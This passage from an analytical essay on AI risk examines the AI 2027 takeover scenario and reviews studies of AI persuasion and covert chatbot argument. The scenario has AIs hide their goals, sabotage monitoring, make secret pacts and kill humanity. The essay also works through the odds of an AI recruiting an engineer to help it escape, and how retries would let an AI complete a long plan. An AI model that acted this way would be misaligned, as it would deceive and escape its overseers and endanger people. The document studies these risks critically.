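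Agent-4's secrecy also depends on a technical change that might not happen. In the story, models switch from reasoning in English to reasoning in long lists of numbers that people can't read, called "neuralese". AI 2027 acknowledges that if the models still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

### From trusted adviser to takeover

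After the vote, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to be loyal to Agent-4. When people ask about this work, Agent-4 pretends the research is too complicated for them to follow. The table shows how the AI systems gain power from then on.

| When | Through trust, advice or persuasion | Through technical means |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | The committee gives Agent-5 more freedom, having seen only evidence in its favour | Agent-5 sabotages the monitoring system, much of which it designed |
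| December 2027 | Senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and it trades political favours among them | Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup but holds back, because people could probably still pull the plug |
| 2028 | Officials accept nearly all its advice, and generals agree to take humans out of the loop to keep up with China | Agent-5 becomes superintelligent, makes a secret pact with DeepCent's AI and runs factories that build a million robots a month |
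| 2029 | The United States and China accept a peace deal that their AI systems proposed | The two AI systems design a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves their goals and not people's |
| Early 2030 | Governments let Consensus-1 build on land where people live | Robot factories spread across prairies and icecaps |
| Mid-2030 | None needed | Consensus-1 releases biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors |

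In the scenario, people willingly defer to AI before it abruptly kills them. In Bales's terms, they are disenfranchised long before they are incapacitated. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The killing comes about two and a half years later, and for most of that time people are delighted with their AI systems. By 2029 diseases have cures, poverty has ended and everyone without a job lives on a generous income from the state.

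The scenario is still a takeover, because an AI system has been aiming for power since September 2027. But an official in it would see much the same things as in slow erosion: excellent advice, growing dependence and one sensible handover after another. The main differences are that an AI system intends the result and the decisive part takes about six months.

AI 2027 also answers Bales's question about force and trade. Agent-5 offers human workers very high pay while it needs them. Consensus-1 kills people once they get in the way of its expansion, by which time it needs nothing from them and they can't fight back. Its goals have no limit, so it never reaches a point where it is satisfied and leaves people alone. Readers who doubt that AI systems would develop such goals can accept most of the story up to 2029 and reject the ending.

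A harder problem is testing the argument in time. An AI hiding its goals and an AI on people's side would both behave well, so good behaviour is weak evidence for either. In the scenario, people grow more trusting with each week that passes without a betrayal, and earlier false alarms about AI have discredited those who still warn about it. The noise test and the probes are more informative because they don't rely on Agent-4's ordinary behaviour, but the probes also raise false alarms, which gives the committee an excuse to carry on.

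### What the authors have since revised

Most of the revisions concern dates. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches people at nearly everything. *AI 2027* now states more prominently that their medians, the years by which they thought such AI was as likely as not to arrive, ranged from 2028 to 2035.

They first moved the dates back. They expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

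Since then, the forecast dates have moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) responded to an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI is accelerating research five months ahead of the schedule in AI 2027.

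All the forecasters behind the update now expect AI systems in 2027 that a company would choose over the world's best human research team, if nobody deliberately slows down. The five-month figure is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

The authors have also found errors in the story itself. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports no sign that the Chinese government has merged its AI projects, which happens in the story by mid-2026. The authors' largest numerical error was to overestimate how concerned the public would become about AI, as measured by one survey. They had assumed that the leading company would by now be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, but they write that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is yet secure against current AI agents.

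AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes another assumption. In the original story one American company dominates, but here it has two rivals only a month behind. People could then ask one company's AI to check another's, the kind of alliance Bales thinks might protect them. The alliance would fail if the AIs made a deal with each other, as the American and Chinese ones do in the original.

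These checks are good evidence about how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will hide their goals or officials will defer to them, because those parts of the scenario are still in the future. AI 2027 itself compares forecasting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

### Convincing a few people over a long time

Agent-5 persuades people through ordinary lobbying and office politics, which it does extremely well. In a note on "superpersuasion", *AI 2027* doubts that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country through a computer screen, and suggests the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5's case is also easy to make, because the committee decided months ago that things were probably fine, and nothing bad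 has happened since.

A takeover by these means would not require average opinion to shift. In the scenario, most Americans support negotiating a pause with China, but this makes no difference because the President listens to OpenBrain. Agent-4 would have lost if two of the six committee members who voted to continue had changed their minds.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that months of contact with an AI would lead one engineer in 100 to help it escape and have no effect on the rest. The average effect in a trial would be 1 percentage point, which sounds negligible. But if 200 engineers had the necessary access, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 engineers, it is about 18%.

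The same arithmetic also applies to the chance that someone reports the AI. If each engineer it approached had a 5% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that nobody in a group of 20 would do so would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. In a group of 200, it would be practically zero. Someone would therefore probably report an AI that asked for help escaping before it found an accomplice, unless it could choose very well whom to ask.

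Agent-5 avoids this danger by never asking anyone to betray anything. A general who takes humans out of the loop believes he is defending his country, and a senator who trades a favour is engaging in ordinary politics, so neither has anything to report. This kind of persuasion depends on a good track record and hours of daily contact, so a trial in which a stranger talks to a chatbot for ten minutes is a poor measure of it. Better evidence would be how often officials follow an AI system's advice and whether they can check it independently. This would also provide much of the evidence needed to assess slow erosion.

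The longer people work with an AI adviser, the more chances they have to catch it in a lie. The danger is greatest if its advice is nearly always good and it slants only the advice that affects its own interests. A minister might then have hundreds of reasons to trust the AI and almost no chance to notice the few times its advice was slanted.

### Could an unreliable AI carry out a long plan?

The takeover scenario assumes an AI that can keep a complicated plan going for months. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's systems are far too unreliable for that. If a system succeeds at a task 80% of the time, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 41% (0.8^4), ten times about 11%, and twenty times about 1%.

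Skorburg considers several routes to takeover and finds that each needs more reliability than this. An AI that captured a government would have to sustain its strategy through failures and opposition. One that hid from the authorities would have to run a criminal business for months or years without getting caught. One that betrayed people after a long period of good behaviour would need robots that could operate without human supply chains.

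In support, he cites Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. On a set of realistic office projects, the leading model met every requirement in only 3% of cases. Companies seem to know about this unreliability, since Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the working agents they could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

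Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each failure is independent of the others. A system that always solves the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two is also right 80% of the time, but it would succeed four times in a row on any task it can do. A plan would then fail only if it included a task the system couldn't do, and adding more steps it could do wouldn't make failure more likely.

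In one of Skorburg's own examples, a test that used actual tax work, the top models succeeded on 78% of single attempts but managed five successes in a row only 29% of the time. If errors were independent, the rate for five in a row would be 0.78^5, which is also 29%. Errors on tax work therefore seem to occur almost at random, and his arithmetic holds up well there.

But an AI can also fix random errors by trying again. If a system has an 80% success rate, at least one of four attempts works 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.2^4). Skorburg gives this figure to show how benchmarks can make a model look better than it is. Retrying also helps an attacker who can tell which attempt worked and faces no consequences for the failures. Such a system's chance of completing a ten-step plan rises from 11% to about 92% if it may try each step up to three times.

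Many technical steps allow this. An AI can rewrite a piece of code until it runs, or practise a break-in on a private copy of the target. Some technical steps need no long plan, as AI models showed in 2026 when they broke into outside systems during tests. But a single bad lie to a suspicious regulator may end the attempt. The objection is therefore stronger for an AI facing alert opponents than for one that people already trust. Officials will forgive a trusted adviser's mistakes and even help to correct them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 working against it and still gives it another chance.

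AI systems are also becoming more reliable, and small gains matter a great deal when reliability is already high. A plan of 100 steps with no retries succeeds 37% of the time if each step works 99% of the time, and 90% of the time if each step works 99.9% of the time. AI systems could therefore fail at long plans for years and then quickly become able to complete them.

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Since longer tasks usually contain more steps, this suggests that AI systems are getting better at avoiding or repairing errors. But the time horizon doesn't directly measure reliability in politics, and software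 is unusually easy to check. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the measure has "huge weaknesses" even for forecasting automated coding, partly because nobody knows what task length would be enough.

Skorburg agrees that the gap "won't stay open forever". He describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo developed its cars for more than a decade before opening the service to the public, starting on new, sunny roads in suburban Phoenix. By June 2026 the cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. AI can become very reliable, but people first chose surroundings that suited these cars.

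He expects employers to do the same by rebuilding human work around what AI can do, and this worries him more than a rebellion. In Kasirzadeh's terms, he thinks AI's unreliability protects people from decisive risks but adds to accumulative ones. Such handovers could be hard to reverse, for the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give.

But the protection might not last as long as the handovers. Employers want AI systems that can work for weeks without supervision, and a takeover would require the same ability. If developers provide it, the barrier to takeover will weaken at about the time companies have dismissed the staff who could have taken the work back. Skorburg's objection is a good reason to expect slow erosion to come first, but it gives little reason to think a takeover would not follow.

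## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The takeover in *AI 2027* may need an AI no more persuasive than a corporate lobbyist. Researchers have since tested AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers. In typed conversations with strangers, the AI systems were clearly more persuasive, apparently mainly because they made more claims than a person has time to type. Most of their effect faded within months.

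### From level with people to ahead of them

Early experiments found AI and people about equally persuasive. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that they found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on attitudes or behaviour, though AI did worse at changing people's intentions.

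*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with people. The models were more persuasive by 0.02 SD, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. But results varied a lot between studies, and when Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the running average rose from slightly below human performance to level with it. They caution that newer studies more often let the AI hold a conversation, so the rise may be due more to this change in set-up than to better models.

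In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking an online quiz for a reward chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who had an incentive to persuade them. Claude was better at steering them towards both right and wrong answers. However, its persuasiveness declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. This is mildly reassuring about slow erosion, because it suggests that such a model may be less effective at changing minds gradually.

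Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of this remained a month later. People who had initially opposed the chatbot's candidate moved further. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes. This was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but advertising barely changes votes. David Rand, one of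 the researchers, told Scientific American that the overall American shift was "not a huge effect".

### What made the 2025 models persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which compared many ways of making a model persuasive. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A conversation moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message did when GPT-4o was the persuader, and 52% more when GPT-4.5 was.

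The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average. These results count against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by working out their individual weaknesses.

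Post-training mattered more than size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. They also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most convincing. With its help, a model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore within reach of people who cannot afford to train a leading model.

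### The contests of 2026

These experiments compared AI only with a control group, so they didn't show how a skilled person would have done. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) answered that question in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Most of the team came from the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and the University of Oxford. The 6,923 people whom the AI and human persuaders tried to persuade had signed up online and earned about £12 an hour.

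In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, using three questions scored from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group, which chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Unlike the information cards that Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group, this chat contained no arguments for a position, so the effects measure the whole shift in opinion. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again.

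The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. They were instructed to supply information, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. Their human opponents varied in skill and in how much help they had.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
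| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who researched their issues and held about five practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | Also practised against the AI, reviewed their past results and saw what it would have said at key moments | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations, who had a week to prepare | 5.9 |

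Experts competed for £1,000 bonuses and the canvassers earned £140 an hour, so the human side had good reason to try. AI moved opinion by about 14 points in the first two experiments, and the coached debaters were also persuasive, moving it by roughly 10. But AI won 48% of its initial opponents over to its position, while the human groups won over between 24% and 34%.

The AI's lead over elite debaters grows to 6.0 points when the debaters are compared only with the AI models in their own experiment. By that comparison, coaching closed about a third of the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human persuader who did better than the AI. Within each group, persuaders differed by less than a point once the researchers allowed for chance.

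Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees a clear trajectory in this research, from AI that matched ordinary people to AI that beats the best human persuaders available. The direction seems right, especially since the human opponents became much stronger over that period. How fast AI improved is harder to judge, because no study has followed models on one fixed test from 2023 to 2026 and researchers were also learning how to get better results from them. The winning instruction used in 2026, for example, came from experiments run in 2025.

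### More claims in less time

In the first two experiments, AI messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test whether these differences explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI models down and limited how much they wrote.

Delays were easy to impose, but the models didn't reliably keep to a word limit, so the researchers reset the limit every day. The next day's limit was (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its average back to 51 by the end if it complied. In practice the constrained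 models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

Constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than unconstrained AI, which erased the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood dropped by only 7.

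The models kept none of their lead at human speed, which suggests that they hadn't won through some special insight into people. Word for word, they were about as good as a well-coached champion debater. The number of claims also predicted how persuasive the human persuaders were. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people.

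The experiment shows that speed and length together produced the lead. The evidence that claims are what persuade people is weaker, because it rests on a correlation, and a partner who takes a minute and a half to reply may also be less persuasive because the conversation is dull. A model with different training might also make better use of psychology. But several psychological strategies had little success in the 2025 experiments, and in 2026 the human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

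Part of AI's lead may come from how slowly people type. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute would say nearly 240 words in the 95 seconds a debater took to write 54. A spoken contest might be much closer, provided the speaker could recall enough facts, but these experiments used only text.

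### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer on a survey is easier than getting them to do something. In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve. It competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

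Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with AI, and its donors also gave about 13 pence more each. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. AI's lead is solid, but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. People are probably more willing to give away a bonus they have just received than their savings.

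Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and found that AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Conversations dense with information, which work best for changing opinions, were less effective at producing political action.

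AI can evidently change what people do, at least when the action is easy. But how much a model changes people's answers to opinion surveys is a poor guide to whether it could get someone to act. This matters most for a takeover by persuasion, which depends on the actions of a few people and hardly at all on their stated opinions.

### What was left after months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

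In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, almost none would have remained after five months, but about 14% did in the 2026 follow-up. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that most of the effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts.

A lasting residual effect of 2 points would matter for slow erosion only if further conversations added to it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this and call for research on it. An experiment that spread covert arguments over eight weeks addresses the question more directly. On current evidence, a strong persuasive effect that mostly fades is more worrying for sudden loss of control than for slow erosion.

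### Outside a paid survey

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk, and they gave 14 minutes of attention, more than most advertisers and campaigners can get. AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but someone who would never join such a study might close the chat after one message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence will be harder. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about mass persuasion, in which messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how convincing they are.

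Linch rates current AI between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and holding public attention. Linch bases this judgement mostly on how little influence AI seems to have had so far. It doesn't contradict the experiments, since a chat with a stranger tests only a small part of what a politician or salesperson does.

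Persuaders and participants were also strangers. A doctor or an old friend might well be more persuasive than the AI, because people already trust them. The same kind of trust could help a long-serving AI adviser like the one in *AI 2027*. An engineer guarding an AI system would at least know that she was talking to an AI, but that may not protect her much. In earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Knowing that the AI was trying to get something from her might help more.

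### Whether being moved by facts reduces autonomy

Argyle points out in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democracy depends on people changing their minds in response to evidence, provided they can consider reliable information about many positions. On this view, a participant who changes her mind after hearing 37 relevant facts would be exercising her autonomy, much like the smoker who quits after seeing the figures on lung cancer.

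But many of the claims were false. In 2025 about 81% of the models' claims were accurate, and accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use information, the newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Participants in 2026 seemed largely unable to notice false claims. Those who heard a larger share of them were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up, and false claims were linked as closely as true ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot.

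In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the reason people change their minds. Developers could therefore probably require accuracy without making their models much less convincing. They would have to check the claims themselves, because 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves the audience about 23 seconds to read, check and reply to each, which is too little time.

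Researchers do not yet know why the number of claims matters, and the answer affects whether autonomy suffers. Hackenburg and colleagues offer some possibilities. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. In both cases people are responding to reasons, so accurate claims would leave their autonomy intact. People may instead take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. An AI that relied on this would exploit a mental shortcut, which comes close to manipulation even if every claim is true.

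AI's effect faded more slowly, which is modest evidence that it didn't persuade people without much thought, since opinions formed that way tend to fade faster. False claims worked about as well as true ones, which suggests the opposite, although a person can weigh a false claim carefully and still believe it. On this evidence, the loss of autonomy in a single conversation is probably small and comes mainly from acting on false information. The loss would be more serious if someone heard only one side from the same assistant every day and stopped looking for the other.

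## Eight weeks of covert argument and the 2026 US midterm elections

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an everyday assistant that quietly argued one side of an issue for two months. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, long enough for people to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

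The issue was universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs, money and AI. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had confidential instructions to argue against their prior view, or for a randomly chosen side if they had been neutral. It could add a sentence or two on the subject at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used it without the instructions, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view openly and at length. To keep people using the chatbot, the researchers paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

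The covert period ran from 5 August to 28 September 2026. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly the effect sizes that fit the data.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
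| When measured | At the end of the eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD above the control group | 1.55 SD above the control group |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and only on the three-question attitude scale. On the question about $1,500 a month, which is the closest to a vote, the effect could easily be zero.

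The two effects were measured after different delays. People gave their final answers minutes after the open conversation, but the chatbot's last covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, covert argument had an effect of 0.10 SD. With a seven-day window, the effect was 0.06 SD. The effect seems to fade, but people chose when to talk about money, so those groups may have differed in other ways. Even 0.10 SD is less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36 SD. Nobody knows how much of that 0.36 SD lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later when the covert effect turned out to be so small.

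### Why the covert argument did so little

The chatbot had few opportunities to argue about basic income, which it mentioned in only 3.4% of its conversations with people in the covert group. After five weeks, only a third of them had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share to only 60% by the end.

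Those who did see one usually saw very little. On average, people in the covert group had about two conversations that touched on basic income, and the sentences naming it typically came to 54 words per conversation. That is roughly 120 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 words in the single open conversation. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that "eight weeks of persuasion" overstates how much persuading happened while the instruction was active.

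The rarity of covert arguments can't fully explain their small effect. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who heard such an argument, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 SD, still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues also used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings to argue they would give the chatbot. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

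The same two models were more persuasive in a separate experiment before the launch, where single conversations with DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument, which fits the earlier finding that conversations containing more claims tend to be more persuasive.

A company could tell its chatbot to argue harder, but more users would notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less likely to say they would recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it any less during the experiment, so the only evidence that the company would lose business is what people said they would do. Outsiders could also catch a company doing this, since covert arguments have to appear in the chatbot's answers. An auditor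 who sent the same questions every month might spot a new slant that no individual user could see.

### What a year of covert argument might add up to

Slow erosion happens only if small effects accumulate. A year contains 6.5 eight-week periods, so if each one shifted opinion by 0.034 SD and nothing faded, the total would be about 0.22 SD. That is roughly three-fifths of the shift that one open conversation produced within minutes. It would be a substantial change, particularly if the person never noticed it.

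The sum assumes that the effect repeats and never fades, and neither is known to be true. A second eight weeks might have a smaller effect, because users would already have heard the best arguments and some would have grown suspicious. It might also have a larger one, because most of the exposure in the experiment came late. Weekly surveys during the experiment showed no growth in the effect, but they used a single question and were too imprecise to rule growth out. If the effect had grown steadily to 0.034 SD, it would have been about 0.017 SD at the halfway point, which is no larger than the surveys' statistical noise.

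A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform in July provides better evidence on fading. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, 0.06 SD after eight weeks, and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

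Fading greatly reduces the total. If *r* is the share of an effect that survives eight weeks, the total after *n* eight-week periods is 0.034 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*). The pilot's eight-week figure gives an *r* of about 0.35, so the total levels off at around 0.05 SD within a few months. Another year of covert argument would add almost nothing, because each new period would only replace what had faded.

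The effect would keep growing if a small part of each push were permanent. About a seventh of AI's effect on opinion remained five to ten months after the debate and canvassing trials. If a seventh of every covert push were permanent, the lasting effect would grow by about 0.03 SD a year, or 0.3 SD in a decade. Nobody has shown that such remnants are permanent or that they add up, and few people will hear the same unanswered argument for ten years. But an eight-week experiment could not rule out such a buildup, which would be the hardest version of slow erosion through persuasion to detect.

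### A small push on very many people

A shift in opinion too small to matter to one person can change the result of a vote. If a provider moved support for a policy by 1 percentage point among its billion users, 10 million people would change sides. The same shift would turn a referendum defeat of 49.6% to 50.4% into a win of 50.6% to 49.4%. Velez and colleagues warn that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

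The 10 million figure is on the high side. The data are also compatible with no effect. The researchers paid people to use the chatbot regularly, steered them towards economic topics, and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. The chatbot also always argued against the user's view, whereas a company trying to win a vote would want to move everyone in one direction, including people who already agreed. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which AI conversations lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days but did not raise it when the AI argued on their side. If that is generally true, a company would gain little from talking to its supporters.

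Rival chatbots could also push in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out. The danger is greatest when one company dominates or when several share an interest. Velez and colleagues give the example of basic income, which AI developers might want the public to accept as an answer to job losses caused by AI.

A person nudged in this way has lost hardly any autonomy, since she can still weigh the policy for herself. But one company has gained influence over a collective decision. This is closer to the loss of political influence described in the gradual disempowerment thesis than to a decline in anyone's judgement.

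### Advertisements and text messages in the midterms

American campaigns had strong reasons to use persuasive AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). This was less than 3% of all spending on campaign advertising, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

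The AI total is probably too low. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project found AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own watch for AI imagery, and they call the result an undercount in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Disclaimers are not much help because more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

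The spending seems to have had little effect. Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat among the candidates most often shown in fabricated videos, won his Senate race in Texas. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

These advertisements are a weak test of AI's persuasiveness, however, because viewers can't raise an objection to an AI-made video and get an answer. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The closest thing to those experiments in the midterms was canvassing by text message.

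Several campaigns used chatbots that companies had trained to sound like a candidate and to hold thousands of personalised text conversations at once, while collecting information on what each voter wanted. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the industry expected a revolution, while others thought campaign texts were annoying no matter who wrote them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to help voters feel that he was listening.

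One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, according to Tadepalli. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At these rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which moved support by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 360 supporters, or 0.36% of the people it texted. If only the long conversations worked that well, it would gain between 36 and 71.

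People ignore texts from human volunteers too, so the response rate doesn't show that AI did worse than volunteers would have. The few people who stayed for an hour texted with the chatbot for far longer than the 14 minutes typical of the debate trials, although that hour may include long gaps.

### Influence operations abroad

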